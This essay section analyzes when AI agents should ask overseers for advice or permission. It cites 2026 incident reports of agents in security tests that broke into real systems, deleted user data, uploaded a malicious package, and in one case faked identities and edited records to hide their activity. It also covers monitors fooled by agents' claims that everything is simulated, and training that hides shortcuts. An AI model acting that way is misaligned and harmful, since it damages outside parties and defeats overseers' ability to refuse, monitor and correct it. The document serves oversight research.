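*Trust Functions* (2026) warns that a student can inherit a weak teacher's errors, and that the problem often gets worse when the cases differ from those in training. It proposes a second predictor that estimates, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each label is correct, so that the student can train on the more trustworthy labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, much as too much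 advice hurt the students in the maze and driving experiments.

These results concern training, where a model learns from many labels and scattered mistakes can average out. An overseer who answers one question in the middle of a job provides a single label, with no others to offset it if it's wrong.

People may also be able to help in ways that take less ability than choosing the action. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that weak supervisors criticize a stronger model's work, on the grounds that critiquing is easier than producing the right answer or judging the whole. Similarly, the biologist who looked at a plot of a fly's front legs could tell that the analysis was wrong without redoing it.

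### How people and AI compare in late 2026

Whether q is below p depends on the task, and in some expert work it now clearly is. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

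If one of those physicians had overruled the system at every disagreement on the hard cases, accuracy would have fallen from 83% to 36%. Access to references had helped the physicians a great deal, since those without them were right in only 22% of the 304 cases, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The article also notes that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, who were not part of the comparison. The physicians were also making their own diagnoses rather than overseeing the system. A doctor who reads the system's reasoning might recognize a correct diagnosis they would not have thought of, or spot a false step.

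Humans did better than models, however, at judging plans for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of research proposals and tested whether models preferred the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers did. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. General progress in AI had therefore not closed this gap by August.

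The 77% figure for human agreement depends on how Baig and colleagues selected and scored the proposals. They kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them with a colleague, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement before the discussions was 53%. For the 77% figure, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so different people could score the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when they used only the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

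The format may also have hurt the models' performance. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models shown two answers to the same question focus too much on how well each answers it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, because people had roughly ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had little reasoning and no web search.

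TASTE scores models against the researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. It therefore can't show who is better at picking research that will succeed. But it directly measures whether a model can predict what experienced researchers want, and an agent that is right about this 60% of the time when choosing between two options should ask them.

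Another test suggests that AI does better once someone has defined the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite broader analyses in which AI's judgment about experiments exceeded a human expert baseline. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025. Experts compared some of these proposals with papers from 2026, without knowing which were AI-written. The AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

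A clear measurement can restore the protection from bad advice that Pac-Man's reward gave students. Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to fix specific faults in small models, such as a tendency to deceive, and used an objective benchmark to test whether each fix worked. A researcher's bad suggestion would have wasted one experiment and then been discarded. But the benchmark can't show whether it measures the right thing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth maximizing and why.

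### What only the overseer can supply

An overseer who knows less than the agent about diagnosis or programming can still know more about what they want. The formula treats both kinds of question alike, but the numbers differ. Suppose an agent that is building an online checkout and its sales reports could ask three questions:

| Question | Agent right alone | Overseer right | Loss if wrong | Value of a binding answer |
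|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two algorithms will be faster? | 90% | 70% | 50 | −10 |
| May customers combine a coupon with a loyalty discount? | 60% | 99% | 50 | +19.5 |
| Which time zone defines a business day? | 50% | 99% | 20 | +9.8 |

Ranking by state importance alone would tie the first two questions and put the third last. If the ranking also accounts for the overseer's reliability, the agent should use none of its budget on the first question and instead settle it by running both algorithms.

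As agents become more capable, they gain less from asking an overseer about the best method. Questions about preferences remain useful until the agent learns this particular person's preferences, because general skill can't reveal something like a store's discount policy. Questions about facts that only the overseer has observed, such as a symptom a patient mentioned to a doctor and nobody wrote down, remain useful for the same reason.

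Overseers can be wrong about what they want because an instruction can rest on a factual mistake. For example, someone might demand a particular database because they wrongly believe it's the fastest. It's up to them whether to prioritize speed, but the agent may be better able to judge which database is fastest. The agent can report the mistake and ask whether speed is the real aim, instead of silently obeying or substituting its own choice.

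Permission differs from both advice and preferences. A person who answers "no" to a request to delete customer records permanently is withholding authority, not making a prediction that could turn out false. An agent doesn't gain that authority by usually being right about technical matters. If it treated the refusal as weak evidence from a less able adviser, it could delete the records anyway, and asking first would give no protection.

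Keeping such refusals binding also makes practical sense because the overseer usually cannot tell from an agent's competence alone whether it has the right goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, jumped skilfully over the coin. In the formula, p is the agent's chance of being right by the overseer's standards, so a capable agent with the wrong goal can have a very low p.

Many real requests mix technical judgment with permission. A patient who is asked "Should we operate?" has to judge the medicine as well as choose. The agent could instead say that surgery has a 90% chance of a cure and a 2% risk of death, while medication has a 60% chance of a cure and almost no risk. The patient can then decide how much risk to accept without knowing more medicine than the agent.

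This division makes the overseer dependent on the agent's description. If the risk of death is really 10%, the patient has authorized something they did not understand. The overseer should therefore use some of the attention saved on technical advice to check the claims behind important requests. They could ask for the source of one decisive number, or have an ordinary program compare the agent's report with its log.

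Answers about goals are most useful before the agent has built anything on a wrong guess, whereas requests for permission often arise just before an irreversible step near the end. An overseer who allows ten questions could let the agent ask several about preferences at the start, but should reserve some for permission requests. If the agent reaches an irreversible step with no questions left, it should stop.

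## Incident reports of agents that did not ask or did not stop

Reserving questions for irreversible steps protects an overseer only if the agent asks at those steps and accepts a refusal. The game experiments assumed both. Their students always followed advice and had no reason to care what the teacher saw, because only the game decided their score. An AI agent with a task to finish can have a reason to avoid asking or being observed, because the overseer may refuse permission or stop it.

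In 2026, AI developers and a government institute published detailed reports of agents that went beyond what anyone had authorized. Some of the agents misjudged the situation and thought an action was allowed, much as an honestly overconfident agent thinks its code will work. Some kept working despite signs that they should stop. At least one hid what it was doing from a person who would have objected.

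### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access to the real internet. They worked for 10 to 34 hours per run without human involvement.

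Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged what it had permission to do. After about 1,800 actions in an exercise against a fictional company, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognized that the company's website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. It then downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

The researchers replayed parts of the run with changes. The model questioned who owned the site or whether the attack was authorized in only 1.5% of reruns. When they interrupted to ask whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had granted it, the model always admitted that it had no permission. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero. A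 clear answer about authorization would probably have prevented the attack, but the model had too little doubt about it to ask.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and issued an abort command, which failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other routes, broke into an outside organization's machine and collected passwords.

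An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It found the public internet, decided that this was a complete replica and attacked a neighboring system. In reruns, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. When reruns began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The original run had no such exit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model stopped because it could end the task or because it was promised no penalty.

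Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case of an agent that did not stop. It planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. Early on, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable, but it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

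Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same tool outputs one at a time and judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness and found no attempt to conceal evidence.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent misjudged its situation or knowingly pressed on. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated three of these cases as closer to operational failures, based on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed.

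### Workarounds and a case of concealment

Agents also failed to stop in less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee was supposed to protect, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

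Fees and access limits are visible obstacles, so the agent in these cases did not need to notice a subtle gap in its knowledge. Such obstacles usually mean that somebody decided to restrict access, and the agent could have asked in one question whether it was allowed to go around them.

*Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a separate incident in which an agent tried to conceal its actions. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. One agent, running Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless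 and considered returning under a new identity.

The agent tried to deceive the maintainer, who was an outsider and not one of the testers who had set the task. But the maintainer was doing the job of an overseer who approves actions. The agent responded to the objection by changing what the maintainer could see, and the maintainer still refused the code.

### How common such behavior is

A case report can establish that a behavior occurred, but it doesn't establish how often the behavior occurs. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. These are high rates, but AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs also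 weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

Simulated versions of the exercise give larger samples. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models seem to do better, but an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these figures don't estimate how often models take such actions in ordinary work.

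Searching old records does not give a reliable rate either. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it left out the set of runs that included it. A wider search began with 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing the few known cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful estimate of the risk, because in most of those runs the agent never had a comparable opportunity.

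Incident reports are also a biased sample. An agent that asks and accepts a refusal causes no incident, so nobody writes a report about it. An agent that successfully conceals its actions also goes unreported. Published cases can therefore show how asking fails, but not how often it works, and they cannot rule out worse behavior that nobody noticed.

### Whether an advice budget would have helped

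None of the agents in Anthropic's four incidents had a person to ask. Still, at some point in each run, a question or an accepted request to stop could have prevented the harm. The same is true of the AISI case.

| Agent | When it could have asked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | After it made its target unreachable | Its command to abort did not work |
| Internal research model | After its target shut down | It had no way to give up the task |
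| Opus 4.7 | After it found the real company | It assumed the company was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's case | Before it uploaded the package | It reasoned that the internet was simulated |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's case | Before it contacted the maintainer | It pursued the task through deception |

More questions would not have helped Opus 4.6 if nobody was there to receive them. A working stop command takes no effort from the overseer, so it should not count against the budget.

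Early advising could have helped by clarifying scope. None of the four sets of instructions in Anthropic's cases specified which systems the model was allowed to touch, and an early question would have exposed that gap. But the effect of the answer might have faded. When the researchers added a reminder of the scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. An answer at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions could therefore have had little influence by the end. Software could repeat the answer before each risky step without using more of the overseer's attention.

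A rule of asking only when uncertain would not have made Opus 4.7 ask in one replay, where it put the chance that it had authorization at 95%. A rule that also considers the possible harm does better. At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If attacking a real target counts as 1,000 points of harm and asking a question counts as 3, asking prevents an expected 50 points of harm and is clearly worthwhile. But when the researchers asked the model why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. An agent that supplies its own estimate can lower it below any threshold for asking.

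This makes a rule triggered by the agent's actions safer than one triggered by its beliefs. An overseer could require approval the first time an agent attacks a machine that its instructions do not name, publishes anything, opens an account or contacts a person. Such a rule would have applied in all five cases in the table. Software would still have had to enforce it, because an agent that ignores a fee or an access limit might also ignore a rule about asking.

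Checks at random moments would have worked much better in some runs than in others. Mythos 5 committed to its plan at about action 70 and published the package around action 1,395, out of 1,881 actions. Three random checks would have had a 97% chance of including at least one between those two moments. Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841, out of 2,074. Ten random checks would have had only an 11% chance of including one between those actions. Raising that chance to 90% would have taken about 190 checks, while requiring approval at first contact would have taken one.

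Overseers also have to check the right evidence. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers to interruptions. This had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Overseers who relied on these answers would have had to ask early, but in the log they could have seen the model trying to register email addresses for more than a thousand further actions.

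### Charging agents for questions

Overseers might try to protect their attention by training agents to ask less, but a result from Google suggests a danger in this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have overstated the improvement.

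Penalizing an agent for asking questions could have a similar effect. The agent could ask fewer questions by finding answers elsewhere, which is what the overseer wants, or by guessing and continuing. This is an inference, since Google's penalty applied to reasoning, not requests for help.

Requests for permission seem especially vulnerable, because the answer is usually yes. Suppose a trainer takes the point values from HiL-Bench and gives an agent 0.3 points for a request that leads to a refusal, but deducts 0.1 for one that leads to approval, on the grounds that it was unnecessary. If the overseer approves 97% of requests, as Claude Code users do, the agent can expect

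0.03 × 0.3 − 0.97 × 0.1 = −0.088 points

for each one. It would learn to stop asking, although the remaining 3% of requests might include the ones that matter most. To avoid this, the trainer would have to reward asking according to the harm a refusal could prevent, or not charge for permission requests at all.

The released version of Mythos 5 was trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic had compared it with a version that was trained without the penalty and that also practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Employees found the released version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the practice tasks and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. Because the two versions differed in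 both respects, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

A hard cap on questions is easier to monitor than a penalty in training. When software blocks a question over the cap, the log still records it, whereas an agent that has learned not to ask leaves no such record. The overseer can then raise the cap if blocked questions turn out to have been important.

### Checks chosen independently of the agent

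When the agent decides when to ask, it also decides which of its actions the overseer sees. An agent with poor judgment won't ask about actions it wrongly considers safe, and a deceptive one can avoid asking about those most likely to be refused. If the agent asks only about harmless choices, it misleadingly looks careful. In simulated tests, Anthropic has also seen agents alter records and hide code changes.

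The usual remedy is to have someone or something other than the agent choose what to check. This helped in AISI's case, where the security team noticed unusual data transfers through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had designed that alarm for the exercise, and it did not depend on the agent reporting anything. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests.

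Independent selection is not enough if the reviewer then relies on the agent's explanation. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions when the model's reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, because the monitor too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. In replications of AISI's exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They obtained similar results with models from other companies and warned that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

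Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions alone did not trigger an alarm. A monitor could therefore check each record both with and without the reasoning, and alert a person if either version looks dangerous. This would probably produce more false alarms, but software would do most of the extra work.

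An automated reviewer can also fail on particular kinds of task. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the reviewer had instructions to allow. A person who checked a few of the approved actions at random might have noticed the problem.

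Random checks can also measure how often an agent fails to ask for permission. Suppose an overseer examines 200 randomly chosen actions and judges that 12 of them needed permission. If the agent asked about only four of those 12, it is probably missing about two thirds of such cases, although the margin of error is wide with so small a sample. Comparing the share of missed cases before and after a change in the penalty for asking would show whether the agent now needs less help or merely requests less.

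The timing of a check matters most when harm can't be undone. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorized activity had begun on July 25 and the alarm came on July 28. Checking an action after it finishes can limit further damage, but irreversible actions need to be blocked before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person without waiting for the agent to ask.
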